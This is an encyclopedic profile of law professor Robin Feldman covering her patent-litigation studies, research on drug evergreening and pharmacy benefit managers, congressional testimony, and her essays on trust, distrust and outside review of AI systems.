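# Robin Feldman: from patents and drug prices to the law of artificial intelligence

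## Education, academic posts and early patent research

Robin Feldman is an American law professor who works on intellectual property, which covers patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets. She teaches at UC Law San Francisco, a public law school called UC Hastings until 2023, and directs its AI Law & Innovation Institute. She made her reputation with studies of patent lawsuits and drug prices.

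Feldman's patent expertise is relevant to AI because the technology unsettles the rights she studies. Developers train AI systems on other people's protected work, and it is unclear whether the law protects what the systems produce. Officials sought her advice on AI early, when she was writing mostly about drugs. Her curriculum vitae, which UC Law SF publishes, lists appearances on the subject before the National Academy of Sciences in 2016 and 2017 and before two federal agencies in 2018.

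Several terms from patent and drug law recur throughout Feldman's work. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner publishes how the invention works. Drug companies can also have regulatory exclusivity, a period in which a regulator will not approve a competing copy of a drug, regardless of patents. Such a copy of a brand-name drug is called a generic, and its maker can sell it once no patent or exclusivity blocks it.

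### Career and centers

Feldman earned a bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1983 and a law degree there in 1989, graduating second in her class. She clerked for Judge Joseph Sneed of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and began teaching as a lecturer at Stanford Law School. She was at Hastings by 2004, when the school gave her its 1066 Foundation Award for Scholarship, according to her UC Law SF profile. The school gave her its Rutter teaching award in 2009. By 2015 she held the Harry & Lillian Hastings chair, and she is now both Arthur J. Goldberg Distinguished Professor of Law and Albert Abramson '54 Distinguished Professor of Law. She has also been a visiting professor at Stanford and UCLA. She advises the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, on its restatement of copyright law. In 2020 she became the first educator from outside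 medicine to receive the Leon I. Goldberg award, which a University of Chicago committee on clinical pharmacology gave her for her work on drug policy.

The centers she has run at the school have changed names. In 2012 she was signing articles as director of the Law & Bioscience (LAB) Project, which she had founded. By the time she sent the Justice Department a draft of *Intellectual Property Wrongs* (Feldman 2013), on the misuse of intellectual property rights, she was director of the Institute for Innovation Law. The expert directory ExpertFile lists the institute's purposes as "data-driven law-making and the active classroom". Data-driven law-making remains the stated aim of the Center for Innovation, or C4i, which she now directs. C4i houses the institute's best-known program, the Startup Legal Garage, in which law students do free legal work for young companies under the guidance of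 lawyers from outside firms. According to a speaker's biography from about 2022 in Stanford Law School's *Emerging Issues in Technology and the Law*, the program serves 60 companies a year, with 120 students applying for 50 places.

Two early books set out the ideas behind Feldman's empirical work. In *The Role of Science in Law* (2009), she argued that American lawyers repeatedly turn to science to avoid hard decisions, and are disappointed each time. In her view, science can inform a legal question, but judges and legislators still have to make the legal choice.

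In *Rethinking Patent Law* (2012), Feldman argues that a patent gives its owner an opportunity to bargain. When the patent office grants a patent, nobody quite knows what it covers or whether it would survive a challenge in court, so it is not much like a deed to land with surveyed borders. Owners and users settle those questions, if at all, by negotiating. Most of that negotiation is private, so there is very little evidence for judging the patent system. Feldman tried to uncover more of it in her next several studies.

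### Tracing patents through shell companies

Among the parties that bargain over patents, Feldman was most interested in patent monetization companies, which earn their money by licensing or suing over patents rather than by making products. Critics call them patent trolls. They have an unusually strong negotiating position because they have no products of their own that could draw a countersuit, as a manufacturer suing a rival would. Patent law also gives defendants no defense for having come up with the idea independently, and even for a defendant that would win in court, a license may well cost less than the lawsuit.

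*The Giants Among Us* (Ewing and Feldman, 2012) examined the largest of these businesses, Intellectual Ventures. Nathan Myhrvold and Edward Jung, both formerly of Microsoft, had founded it in 2000, and it had raised at least $5 billion from investors including Apple, Google, Intel, Sony and university endowments. Peter Detkin, who helped build the company, had coined the term "patent troll" while working at Intel earlier. The company described its business as a kind of venture capital for inventions. It would not disclose which patents it owned, and it held them through shell companies, which are legal entities with no staff or trade of their own.

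Tom Ewing, a patent lawyer whom the article credits with the research, started from the few dozen shells that journalists had already named. He looked them up in state corporate registers and noted what they had in common. All were limited liability companies, generally registered in Delaware or Nevada, at the addresses of the same three registration agents. Many had two-part names that sounded machine-made, such as Steinbeck Cannery LLC. In Nevada, three of the known shells had the same manager, Gigaloo LLC, and a search for Gigaloo turned up seven more companies of the same type. Ewing lengthened the list by repeating this process many times.

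Patent office records provided a second kind of evidence. Anyone who buys a pending patent application must file a new signed power of attorney to take it over. Ewing found the signatures of Intellectual Ventures' founders and staff on the forms for the suspected shells. One lawyer had signed for 139 different shells. Because the signatures were largely independent of the corporate registers, a company that matched in both sources was probably not included by chance.

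The list had 1,276 shells, which held roughly 8,000 US patents and 3,000 pending applications in May 2011. Ewing and Feldman extrapolated the larger totals from there. Of the shells meant to hold patents, 954 had some on record, at an average of 8.5 each, and 242 had none. Ewing and Feldman assumed that the 242 also held patents, not yet recorded, at the same average, which brought the total to about 10,000 US patents. They then multiplied by two to four to allow for foreign filings, added applications on the same basis, and arrived at between 29,000 and 58,000 patents and applications worldwide. The article's introduction gives this as "30,000-60,000 patents", without mentioning that it includes applications.

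Ewing and Feldman said that the true portfolio could be substantially smaller or larger. Two checks support the order of magnitude of their estimate. An estimate based on the company's patent spending also gave about 10,000 patents in the United States, and the company referred to about 35,000 "invention assets", a term it did not define. Ewing sold access to the underlying database to commercial customers.

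In 2010 Intellectual Ventures agreed to pay Digimarc, a technology company, $36 million over three years for exclusive rights to nearly all its patents, plus 20 percent of the profits from licensing them. Digimarc kept the right to use the patents in its existing business. Under such a deal, a company that makes products could earn money from patent demands on other companies without making them itself.

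Ewing and Feldman considered the arguments in favor of such companies. A large buyer of patents might pay inventors whom manufacturers had ignored, connect inventors with firms that could use their ideas, or protect its investors by keeping dangerous patents out of other hands. They concluded that the more likely effect was a tax on current production, and they called for more regulatory oversight and more disclosure of who owns what. The tracing is a solid argument for disclosure, since it should not take four years to find out who owns a patent. It is weaker evidence of a tax, because a list of holdings does not show what the holder charges for them or what the payers would have done with the money.

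### Counting the lawsuits

In the America Invents Act, the patent reform of 2011, Congress directed its investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study suits by plaintiffs that make no products. The GAO asked Lex Machina, a litigation-data firm that had begun as a Stanford project, for a random sample of 100 patent suits from each year between 2007 and 2011. Feldman and two colleagues from the firm classified the parties and later published their own analysis, *The America Invents Act 500* (Jeruss, Feldman and Walker, 2012). They reported that monetization companies, defined as those whose primary focus was income from licensing and litigation, had brought 22 percent of the sampled suits in 2007 and almost 40 percent in 2011. Universities, which some writers class as patent trolls, made up 0.2 percent of first-named plaintiffs.

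In a sample of a hundred cases a year, a share of 40 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Feldman, Jeruss and Ewing went on to classify every patent suit from 2007, 2008, 2011 and 2012, roughly 13,000 cases involving almost 30,000 patents. In a summary for the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2013), they gave the monetizers' share as 24 percent in 2007 and 58 percent in 2012. The 2012 figure varies slightly between versions. It is 56 percent in a Lex Machina press release (2013) and 58.7 percent in a draft cited by Bessen and Meurer (2014) in *The direct costs from NPE disputes*.

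Very few of these cases reached a judge's decision on the merits. According to Lex Machina, 75 percent of the monetizers' finished cases settled and less than 1 percent were decided at trial or later. Suits by companies that make products settled almost as often, 72 percent of the time, although people often cite early settlement as the mark of a patent troll.

Before the study was published, the White House cited a draft in its 2013 report on patent assertion for the finding that monetizers brought almost 60 percent of suits. IPWatchdog's *Massive Litigation Spike in Response to America Invents Act* (2013) noted the citation and objected that the GAO had reached a far lower figure. From a sample of 500 suits, the GAO reported that non-practicing entities, its term for patent owners that make no products, had brought about a fifth, and that companies that make products had brought most.

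The two figures come from the same sample but differ partly because the GAO pooled five years, while the 40 percent covers only the last year. But a series that rises from 22 percent to almost 40 should average more than a fifth, so the two teams presumably also classified some plaintiffs differently. An inventor who sues over their own patent, a failed startup trying to recover something for its investors, and a subsidiary that holds patents for a manufacturer all make no products. Whether each counts as a "troll" depends on the definition, which can change the total considerably.

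Cotropia, Kesan and Schwartz (2014), in *Unpacking Patent Assertion Entities (PAEs)*, made this complaint in detail. They classified the patent holders in 2,520 suits from 2010 and 5,185 from 2012 into eight types, with separate categories for individual inventors and failed startups, and they released their data, which earlier researchers in the field had not done. Their more damaging point was that counting suits exaggerated the rise in monetizers' litigation. Until September 2011, a patent owner could sue dozens of unrelated companies in one case. The America Invents Act ended this, so a plaintiff who would once have filed one suit against twenty defendants now had to file twenty suits. Monetizers were the plaintiffs most likely to sue many companies at once, so their share of suits would have jumped in 2012 even if they had sued no more companies than before. Cotropia and colleagues found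 only a modest real increase between 2010 and 2012 and called the supposed explosion "almost completely a myth". Lex Machina's later analysis also attributed much of the overall rise in patent suits between 2010 and 2013 to the new rule, according to Managing IP's *The overstated effect of patent trolls on litigation*.

This criticism seems right but limited. It means that the rise from 24 to 58 percent overstates the change, but it casts much less doubt on the 58 percent figure itself. When Cotropia and colleagues combined all their non-manufacturing types, the combined category accounted for a majority of the companies sued in 2012. Feldman later replied, in a footnote to an article she wrote with the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, that the old way of counting had made the earlier figures misleadingly low.

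The expanded study also counted defendants, which avoids the problem. The number of companies that monetizers sued fell slightly from 2011 to 2012 but was still about double the number in 2007 and 2008. That looks like real growth, but it does not show that monetizers' share of defendants rose, because the GAO found that the number of defendants in patent suits of all kinds grew by about 129 percent between 2007 and 2011.

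### Licensing demands and new products

Patent suits, however many there are, might be worth having if they spread useful technology. In this middleman defense, an inventor with no factory sells a patent to a specialist, who finds a manufacturer that can use the idea. If this is true, some of the manufacturers who take licenses should end up making something new.

For *Do Patent Licensing Demands Mean Innovation?*, Feldman and Lemley (2015) surveyed in-house lawyers at companies that make products. They received 181 responses from across 11 industries, 97 of them from lawyers whose companies had received patent demands. Among those whose companies had taken licenses from monetizers, 92 percent said that such licenses led to new products or features no more than a tenth of the time. The licenses hardly ever came with technical know-how, staff or joint ventures. "Virtually every license my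 company has taken has been to ensure freedom of action", one lawyer wrote, for products it already sold.

Feldman and Lemley were surprised that other patent owners did little better. About three-quarters of respondents gave the same "rarely or never" answer for licenses from competitors, other manufacturers and even universities. If anything, this weakens the case against monetizers in particular and makes it a case against license demands that arrive after a company has developed its product, when the company has little left to learn from them. Feldman and Lemley cautioned that they had not studied deals in which a company seeks technology before it builds anything, and said that such deals have led to valuable drugs and other products.

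Feldman and Lemley listed most of the survey's obvious weaknesses. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody knows how closely they resemble companies in general. Seventy percent of those who had received demands worked at firms with annual revenue above $100 million, so small startups are barely represented. Because the subgroups are small, Feldman and Lemley warned against reading statistical significance into any of the results. IPWatchdog's *Biased Findings on Patent Licensing Belie Clear Empirical Evidence* (2015) went further and argued that they had surveyed the wrong parties and ignored the best evidence, the technology in the patents themselves. A lawyer whose company has just paid for a license is not a neutral judge of its worth. Feldman and Lemley had anticipated this objection, arguing that only the company taking the license knows what it did with the technology, and that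 these lawyers often negotiate as patent owners too. They also suggested surveying the other side. With answers as lopsided as 92 percent, the bias would have to be very large for the middleman theory to hold for this kind of demand, though a sample like this cannot rule that out.

Feldman and Evan Frondorf, a fellow at her institute, surveyed companies that had recently gone public. According to a Reuters report listed by ExpertFile, 40 percent had faced patent suits or licensing demands around the time of the offering, far more than earlier in their lives. In a short follow-up to the licensing survey, Feldman and Lemley (2016) addressed the argument that a patent can be valuable without any transfer of technology, because the power to exclude rivals gives someone a reason to bring a product to market. They accepted that this might sometimes justify a patent, but argued that it could not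 justify most demands from monetization companies.

In a later survey, *The Sound and Fury of Patent Activity*, Feldman and Lemley (2018) reported that a significant majority of respondents had faced no licensing demands. They acknowledged that these companies may be smaller and less innovative than those that do face demands, but large parts of American business never deal with the problem.

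## Drug patents, drug prices and testimony to Congress

By 2017, drugs had become Feldman's main subject. A patent can determine whether a drug has any competition, while for most companies outside the industry a patent demand is an occasional expense. In *May Your Drug Price Be Evergreen* (2018), she measured how often companies prolong a drug's protection by adding patents or exclusivities, a practice called evergreening.

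Generics reach the American market under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Instead of repeating the original clinical trials, a generic maker only has to show that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug. It must also address every patent that the brand-name company has listed for that drug in the Orange Book, a public register kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA does not check whether a listed patent actually covers the drug. The generic maker can wait for a patent to expire or argue that it is invalid or does not apply, which often brings a lawsuit. If the brand-name company sues in time, the FDA generally has to wait 30 months before approving the generic.

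According to Feldman, the first generic can cut a drug's price by as much as 20 percent, and several generics together can eventually cut it by 80 to 85 percent. Delaying generics by a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker of a blockbuster drug.

### Counting added protections

The FDA updates the Orange Book every month, but at the time it kept only the latest edition online. Feldman's team got archived copies from another researcher and typed in every patent and exclusivity added between 2005 and 2015, more than 160,000 cells of data. They treated each new drug application as one drug, so two strengths of the same tablet counted once, but a tablet and a capsule with separate applications counted twice. They counted patents, exclusivities and "use codes", which are companies' short descriptions of the approved uses that patents cover, as added protections.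 They left out biologics, complex drugs made in living cells, because the FDA's register for those did not list patents.

Feldman found that almost 40 percent of the 3,372 drugs on the market had gained some protection during those years. The number of drugs gaining a patent rose from 166 in 2005 to 300 in 2015, and the number of patents added rose from 349 to 723. Her most quoted result is that 78 percent of the drugs associated with new patents were existing drugs. She concluded that companies were largely "recycling and repurposing" old medicines, and that this was normal across the industry.

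The 78 percent is easy to misread because it pools eleven yearly counts, and a drug is counted in every year in which it gained a patent. A drug approved in 2006 that gained patents in 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012 would be counted once as new and three times as existing. In all, 1,059 different drugs gained a patent during the period, and 569 of them, more than half, gained one in the year of their approval, as new drugs receiving the kind of patent that the system is supposed to reward. The figure of almost 40 percent is also easy to misread, because it includes the original patents of drugs that reached the market during the study.

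Feldman's count of best-selling drugs is better evidence of evergreening. For 106 top sellers, she took the latest expiry date among the original protections, generally those listed by the end of the second month after approval. She then looked for protections added later that extended this date. The companies had extended protection at least once for 76 of the drugs (72 percent) and more than once for 54 (51 percent). For drugs approved before 2005, she treated everything already listed as original, so she would have missed any earlier extensions.

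Exclusivities as a whole showed no trend, but the number of drugs gaining one valuable kind, orphan drug exclusivity, rose from 9 to 27 a year. It gives a company seven years of exclusivity for a drug that treats a disease affecting no more than 200,000 Americans. Feldman objects that companies can divide a larger group of patients into groups small enough to qualify, or get the exclusivity for drugs that have existed for decades. Patients with a rare neuromuscular disease had long received one such drug, 3,4-diaminopyridine, for free. Another company then obtained orphan designation for a slightly modified version and projected a price of between $37,500 and $100,000 a year.

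### How companies prolong protection

Feldman uses the dementia drug Namenda to show how the steps work together. The FDA approved one version in October 2003 and another in April 2005. In 2007 the company added protection until 2014 for the 2005 version, and in 2009 it added protection until 2015. Meanwhile it developed a longer-acting version, Namenda XR, which the FDA approved in 2010 under a separate application. In 2011 the company extended XR's protection to 2029. It then encouraged doctors and patients to switch to XR before generics of the original arrived.

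The switch matters because most state laws let pharmacists substitute a generic only if it matches the prescribed product in features such as dosage and strength. Once a doctor prescribes the new version, the pharmacist cannot fill the prescription with a copy of the old one. Generic makers advertise little and depend on substitution for their sales.

Feldman says these maneuvers extended Namenda's protection by at least 24 years, a total that combines different versions of the drug. The patents on XR did not stop anyone from copying the original, and they would have kept out competition mainly if patients had switched to XR before generics of the original arrived. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that made the company keep selling the original tablets until generics arrived.

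Feldman's *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing* (2023) follows best-selling drugs through their time on the market and gives a cruder example. A company took a pill that already had a digestive coating and put it inside a capsule that had no effect, and the old pill rolled out when someone cut the capsule in half.

### Petitions, settlements and rebates

Companies can also delay competition without adding a patent. Anyone may file a formal request with the FDA, called a citizen petition, and a brand-name company can use one to ask the agency to withhold approval of a generic or require further tests. Feldman and colleagues studied the timing of these petitions in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017). In her 2018 article, she described the finding as evidence of the extent to which companies use petitions as a last-ditch effort to hold off generics.

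Late filing is suspicious, since a company with a real safety concern would presumably want to raise it early. It does not prove bad faith, because some objections concern a particular generic and make sense only when that product is close to approval. It also does not show how much delay a petition caused. Congress has limited the damage by giving the FDA 150 days to consider petitions that could affect a generic's approval.

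*Drug Wars* (2017), which Feldman wrote with Evan Frondorf, covers petitions and other tactics, including "pay for delay". In these deals, a brand-name company settles a patent suit by giving the generic maker money or some other benefit to stay off the market for a time. Both companies gain, but the public loses the competition that the lawsuit might have brought.

In *Drugs, Money, and Secret Handshakes* (2019), Feldman examined pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that negotiate drug prices for insurers and decide which drugs a health plan favors. They obtain rebates from drug makers and may keep part of the money. Feldman argues that this gives them a reason to prefer an expensive drug with a large rebate to a cheap drug with none.

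Suppose an established drug has a list price of $100 and a $40 rebate, and a new rival costs $50 with no rebate. The rival is cheaper for the plan, at $50 against $60 after the rebate. But a benefit manager that keeps a share of rebates earns more from the established drug, and a patient who has not yet met a deductible may have to pay the full $100. The established company can also offer its rebate only if the plan excludes the rival. Since the rival starts with few sales, even a much lower price may not make up for the rebate the plan would lose on everyone who stays with the old drug.

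This account of the incentives is convincing, and it explains why a cheaper drug may not lower what patients pay. The size of the effect is harder to establish because rebate contracts are secret, and benefit managers can answer that they pass much of the money on to insurers, who use it to hold down premiums. Feldman's demand for transparency follows from this secrecy, much as it did from her patent work on shell companies.

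### One period of protection per drug

Feldman's main remedy for evergreening is a rule she calls "one-and-done". When the FDA approved a drug, the company would choose one period of protection and give up the rest. It might choose a patent if many years remained on it after development, or an exclusivity if few did. A generic maker would then face only the chosen protection.

Feldman allows that Congress might lengthen the available periods in exchange, since companies could no longer add one to another. She would also simplify the rest of the system, including the rule that gives the first successful generic challenger six months as the only generic on the market. This reward gives challengers a reason to sue, but it has also helped make pay-for-delay deals possible. Feldman suggests granting it only when a challenger invalidates a patent, and raises the possibility of abolishing it.

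Feldman expected some lawyers to object that taking away patent rights would be an unconstitutional taking of private property. She answers that patents, unlike rights in land, are privileges that the government grants for a public purpose. The Supreme Court expressly left the question open in 2018, so her answer is less secure than she makes it sound.

A more practical difficulty is that companies sometimes discover valuable new uses for a drug years after its approval. Under one-and-done, a company that had already used up its period of protection would have much less reason to pay for the trials. Feldman accepts that new uses and better dosages can help patients, but she doubts that they justify so large a reward and would rather have researchers look for more significant advances. Her preference is reasonable, but her count does not measure how many useful improvements Congress would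 give up by adopting the rule.

### What patent counts leave out

Critics raised this problem while the study was still a draft. Written Description's *data for evergreening debate* (2017), a post on a patent-law blog, praised the data but pointed out that Feldman had none on prices or on when generics arrived. *Why do drug prices remain so high?*, UC Law San Francisco's summary of the study, reports that the maker of the opioid OxyContin extended its protection 13 times. The blog had replied to a similar count in the draft that generic oxycodone, the same active ingredient, was probably widely available. It also defended extended-release and dissolvable versions as improvements that patients want.

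Erika Lietzan, a law professor, and Kristina Acri, an economist at Colorado College, later complained mainly about the lack of relevant data in *Solutions Still Searching for a Problem* (2023). Acri returned to the point in *Solutions Still in Search of a Problem* (2026), which is about biologics. She argued that what matters is whether a drug's patents, however many there are, keep competitors out for an unusually long time.

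The dispute reached Congress again in November 2026. Merith Basey, head of the advocacy group Patients For Affordable Drugs Now, had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 74 percent of the drug patents granted between 2005 and 2015 were for existing products. The IP Policy Institute (IPPI), a research center at the University of Akron's law school, replied in a letter of November 23 that this was unsurprising, because patents on later formulations and uses will always be for existing products. It added that "none of them stops generic copying of the original product".

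The 74 percent almost certainly comes from Feldman's draft. Its abstract, as quoted by Written Description, reported that every year "at least 74% of the drugs" associated with new patents were existing drugs. The figure is therefore a share of drugs, but in the version that IPPI attributes to Basey it is a share of patents. Feldman did count patents, but her published results do not divide them between new and existing drugs. In the final article, she replaced the figure with the overall 78 percent. The final table also shows shares below 74 percent in two years, 72.9 percent in 2005 and 73.6 percent in 2009. The law school's summary still gives the old figure, which may help explain why it is still used.

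IPPI is right about patents on a separate new version, such as Namenda XR, but "none of them" is too broad as a general statement. Feldman counted patents by drug application, so an added patent in her data was one the company had listed against that same application. According to *Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA* (2026), the FDA cannot approve a generic until such patents expire or a challenger defeats them in court. But a generic maker can sometimes leave a patented use off its label, and IPPI notes that brand-name companies decline to sue in more than a third of challenges. An added patent is therefore a possible obstacle, and its effect varies from drug to drug.

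Evidence on that effect is mixed. IPPI cites research showing that the time from a brand-name drug's launch to its first generic has stayed at about 13 to 14 years for decades, while patent counts rose. It also cites a University of Akron study, *Pharmaceutical "Nominal Patent Life" Versus "Effective Patent Life," Revisited* (2024), by Emily Michiko Morris and Joshua Kresh. Morris and Kresh found no significant correlation between a drug's number of patents and its effective patent life among 131 of the top-selling drugs of 2012, though they called Feldman's database the most thorough of its kind.

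The letter also says that a 2024 study by the US Patent and Trademark Office concluded that neither the number of patents on a drug nor their expiry dates reliably predict when competitors launch. I-MAK Exposed, a campaign site targeting I-MAK, another group that counts drug patents, quotes the same study as calling raw patent totals "an imprecise way to measure" a drug's protection.

On the other side, Charu Gupta, an economist at UCLA, tried to isolate the effect of having several patents on one drug. *One product, many patents* (2023) reports that they substantially delay generics and lead to very little additional drug development. Gupta's finding can be true even if Morris and Kresh are right. A profitable drug attracts both more patents and more challengers, so a comparison across drugs may show no correlation even if each extra patent causes some delay. Gupta's result supports Feldman's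 conclusion better than Feldman's own count does. It fits Feldman's picture of recycled medicines less well, because Gupta found that the more novel drugs had the longer extensions.

Feldman had anticipated part of this criticism. In the 2018 article she acknowledged that competitors can overturn or avoid weak patents, but argued that the litigation is a waste. Her account of switching patients to new versions of a drug also explains how a patent can reduce competition without blocking copies of the original. Both arguments are sound, but the dates of generic entry are still missing. Feldman made the article's data public and directed readers to a list of donors to her institute.

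### Hearings and pending bills

Feldman has testified repeatedly on drug prices. In June 2016 she appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee at a hearing on the CREATES Act, which senators had already introduced. Generic makers need samples of a brand-name drug to prove that their copies are equivalent, and some brand-name companies had refused to sell them any. The bill let generic makers sue for samples, and Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of a spending law.

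Feldman testified before the House Ways and Means Committee's health subcommittee in March 2019, the year her book on rebates came out, and before the Senate Finance Committee in 2023, at a hearing on pharmacy benefit managers. Congress has made more progress on benefit managers than on evergreening, and it has not adopted her one-and-done proposal. Millman (2026), in *Testimony on How Competition and Transparency Lower Prescription Drug Costs*, described significant progress on benefit managers over the past year but said more was needed for the savings to reach patients.

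McDermott (2026) reported in *Patents Pitted Against PBMs in Senate Judiciary Hearing on U.S. Drug Prices* that the five witnesses at the November 17, 2026 hearing, where Basey testified, alternately blamed drug companies and benefit managers for high prices. Feldman blames both in her books. NCPA, a trade group for independent pharmacists, reported in *Senate Judiciary pushes for transparency and increased drug cost competition in hearing* (2026) that the committee's senior Republican and Democrat both wanted further legislation on benefit managers.

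Three patent bills were pending at the time, including the Drug Competition Enhancement Act (S. 1040) and the Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act (S. 2658). The first is aimed at companies that switch patients to a new version of a drug to avoid generic competition. The second deals with inconsistencies between what companies tell the FDA and what they tell the patent office.

The third, the ETHIC Act (S. 2276 and H.R. 3269), comes closest to Feldman's proposal, though it is much narrower. It concerns patents on obvious variations of an invention that the same owner has already patented. The patent office allows these if the owner files a "terminal disclaimer", agreeing that the new patent will expire no later than the earlier one. Under the bill, an owner suing a generic maker could use only one patent from each group linked in this way. IPWatchdog's *Consumer, Patient Groups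 Push for Fast Markup of ETHIC Act* (2026) reported that supporters wanted to go further and cancel every patent in a group if one proved invalid.

IPPI objects that the owner would have to choose before learning which patents the generic infringes. The same objection would apply more strongly to one-and-done, under which the company would choose at approval, possibly years before any generic existed. A House subcommittee heard testimony on the ETHIC Act in June 2026, but in November LaPointe (2026) reported in *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress* that industry opposition and delays had stalled drug-price reform.

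## How Feldman came to write about trust in AI

Feldman wrote about automated decisions years before her studies of patent lawsuits and drug prices. In the early 2000s the US government was expanding its use of biometrics, automated methods of identifying people by their bodies or behavior, such as fingerprint matching and facial recognition. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had renewed interest in using the technology for border control, airports and identity cards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained in *Biometrics* (2003) that companies were marketing the technology as a "silver bullet" for terrorism when it had undergone very little independent testing.

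In *Considerations on the Emerging Implementation of Biometric Technology* (2003), Feldman argued that no amount of spending on standards and data protection would make biometric systems foolproof, because people and machines would make mistakes and some people would cheat. She wanted the government to give individuals a way to review and challenge biometric determinations, and she proposed a legal framework for doing so when an administrative agency made the decision. For example, if a border agency's scanner wrongly matched a traveler to a name on a watch list, the traveler would need a way to show the mistake. Feldman's institute dates her AI scholarship to 2004, and this article from the year before is probably the nearest thing to its beginning.

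### Advice to the Army and federal agencies

Feldman's biographies repeatedly mention three government exercises on AI but give differing dates for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) held a forum in Washington on July 6 and 7, 2017. The agenda, printed in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave Feldman seven minutes on patent law and legal challenges, so the organizers evidently wanted her as a patent expert. The GAO published its report on March 28, 2018, which may partly explain the differing dates. Feldman spoke to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, on November 14, 2018, according to the agency's agenda (2018).

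The third occasion is harder to date. The Army Cyber Institute, a think tank at West Point, runs workshops in "threatcasting", a method of planning against threats about ten years away. Feldman's biography for the FTC hearing mentions a threatcasting exercise on the "weaponization of data". An August 2016 workshop included that theme, but *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2019) does not list her among the participants. *Threatcasting West, 2017* (Threatcasting Lab, 2017) does not include her school among the universities it names for a workshop the following May. The exercise must have taken place by March 14, 2018, when the blog post *Legal Automation* (2018) reproduced the abstract of the essay that came out of it. Natalie Vanatta of the Army Cyber Institute spoke in the same session of the GAO forum as Feldman. If the two first met there, Feldman would have joined a workshop in the second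 half of 2017 or early 2018.

Participants in the 2016 workshop first listened to experts on subjects from psychology to economics. Small groups then invented a story about a particular person facing a problem in 2026 and worked backward from it. They looked for steps the Army could take to prevent the outcome, and for warning signs that it could not control. In one story, attackers used household devices to disable an automated supply chain and eventually set off a dirty bomb in Manhattan.

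Johnson, who wrote the report, explained weaponized data in similar terms. An automated system relies entirely on its data for information about the world, so anyone who falsifies the data can make the system respond to conditions that do not exist. The more decisions people hand over to such systems, the faster the damage spreads from computers to physical things.

At the FTC hearing, Feldman drew partly on her contact with startups. A biophysics company looking for non-addictive painkillers had told her that producing one usable AI agent cost about $10,000. While still at a university, the company's founder had been able to use a federally funded network with 1,000 graphics processors. Feldman thought such costs could be a barrier for the youngest companies. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who had seen perhaps 300 early AI startups, disagreed. He said that startups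 with the right talent had generally managed to train their systems, according to the transcript, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018).

### An emergency caused by corrupted data

Feldman turned the Army exercise into a short essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Importance of Trust & Distrust* (2018), for the law journal *Green Bag*. She imagines a public health emergency, caused by corrupted data rather than a virus, that begins in Asia and disrupts the American health care system. The emergency makes people doubt what the government tells them, and some groups turn to other sources, some of them unreliable and some ill-intentioned.

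At that point a technical repair is no longer enough, because people who have stopped believing official information have little reason to believe an official announcement that the data are now correct. Feldman concludes that someone other than the system's makers and operators has to vouch for it. In a passage of the essay quoted by the AI Law & Innovation Institute, she calls for review "entirely outside the system itself" by industry or public bodies.

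Feldman's model is the FDA, and her example comes from the drug market she was studying at the time. An ordinary citizen may never understand how a company makes an interchangeable biologic, a copy of a complex drug that a pharmacist can substitute for the original, but might still take it because they trust the FDA.

The institute points out that Feldman published this 18 months before COVID-19 emerged in China. The forecast was partly luck, since a health emergency from Asia was a common worry after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the one she described had a different cause from COVID-19. Her account of the public's reaction was more than luck, and her argument depends on it.

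### Reasons for distrust

Feldman put distrust in the title because she thought people could go wrong in two ways. They could trust AI too little and lose what it could do for them, or expect too much and be badly disappointed when it failed, which she thought could lead to social unrest. She wanted the law to help people stay between these extremes and tolerate the ambiguity. The essay offers three general principles for this, meant for property law as well as regulation. A version for judges, *Technology Law* (2019), followed a year later.

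Feldman told the FTC that people easily trust data too much. If you show them some data and tell them a sophisticated algorithm is behind it, she said, "they'll follow you off a cliff". Preston McAfee, an economist on the same panel, had described how two small gray stickers could make an automated driving program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. No human would make that mistake, so a driver who trusted the car completely would not be watching for it.

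Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist, and Martha Minow, a law professor, make a similar case in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They note that distrust makes people vigilant, which can protect them from exploitation. In their best example, public distrust of X-rays led to demands for regulation, and X-rays became widely trusted after regulators, professional training and safety standards dealt with the dangers. If AI follows the same course, early distrust will have been useful.

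Dwork and Minow also mention an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system came to trust it less, perhaps because they saw how inaccurate it was. If so, their lower trust was an improvement. The procedures Feldman proposed in 2003 for challenging decisions might likewise lower trust in a poor system, which would be a reason to adopt them.

Dwork and Minow raise a more serious problem with outside review, which is that it will not produce trust if people do not trust the reviewers. In Feldman's own scenario, people have stopped believing the government, which includes the FDA. She also allows for private reviewers, but an industry body would have to convince people that it was not protecting its members.

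Trust in physicians and hospitals fell during and after the pandemic, from 72 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2024, according to a survey of more than 443,000 American adults reported by Brewminate. The survey did not measure trust in the FDA, but the decline makes it harder to assume that a medical authority can lend its credibility to something else. Feldman's essay is a good argument for setting up outside review before an emergency, while people might still believe the reviewers, but it is less helpful after one.

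### Medicine as a model

A year later Feldman developed the medical comparison in *Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Space* (2019), written with Ehrik Aldana and Kara Stein, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They responded to the common complaint that medical AI is a "black box" whose reasoning nobody can follow by arguing that medicine is already something of a black box. Doctors and scientists understand a good deal about how treatments work, but far from everything, and patients understand much less. Most people accept treatment anyway. They proposed studying how medicine earns this confidence and building similar structures and expertise for AI.

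One such structure would be a government body that sets standards for data. As the AI Law & Innovation Institute summarizes the proposal, the standards would cover the following:

- The purpose of a dataset, its intended uses, its possible misuses, and any legal or ethical concerns. A hospital's billing records, for instance, show what it charged for, and they can be a poor guide to who was ill.
- Accuracy, completeness and archiving. An archived copy would let an investigator check whether someone had altered the records later.
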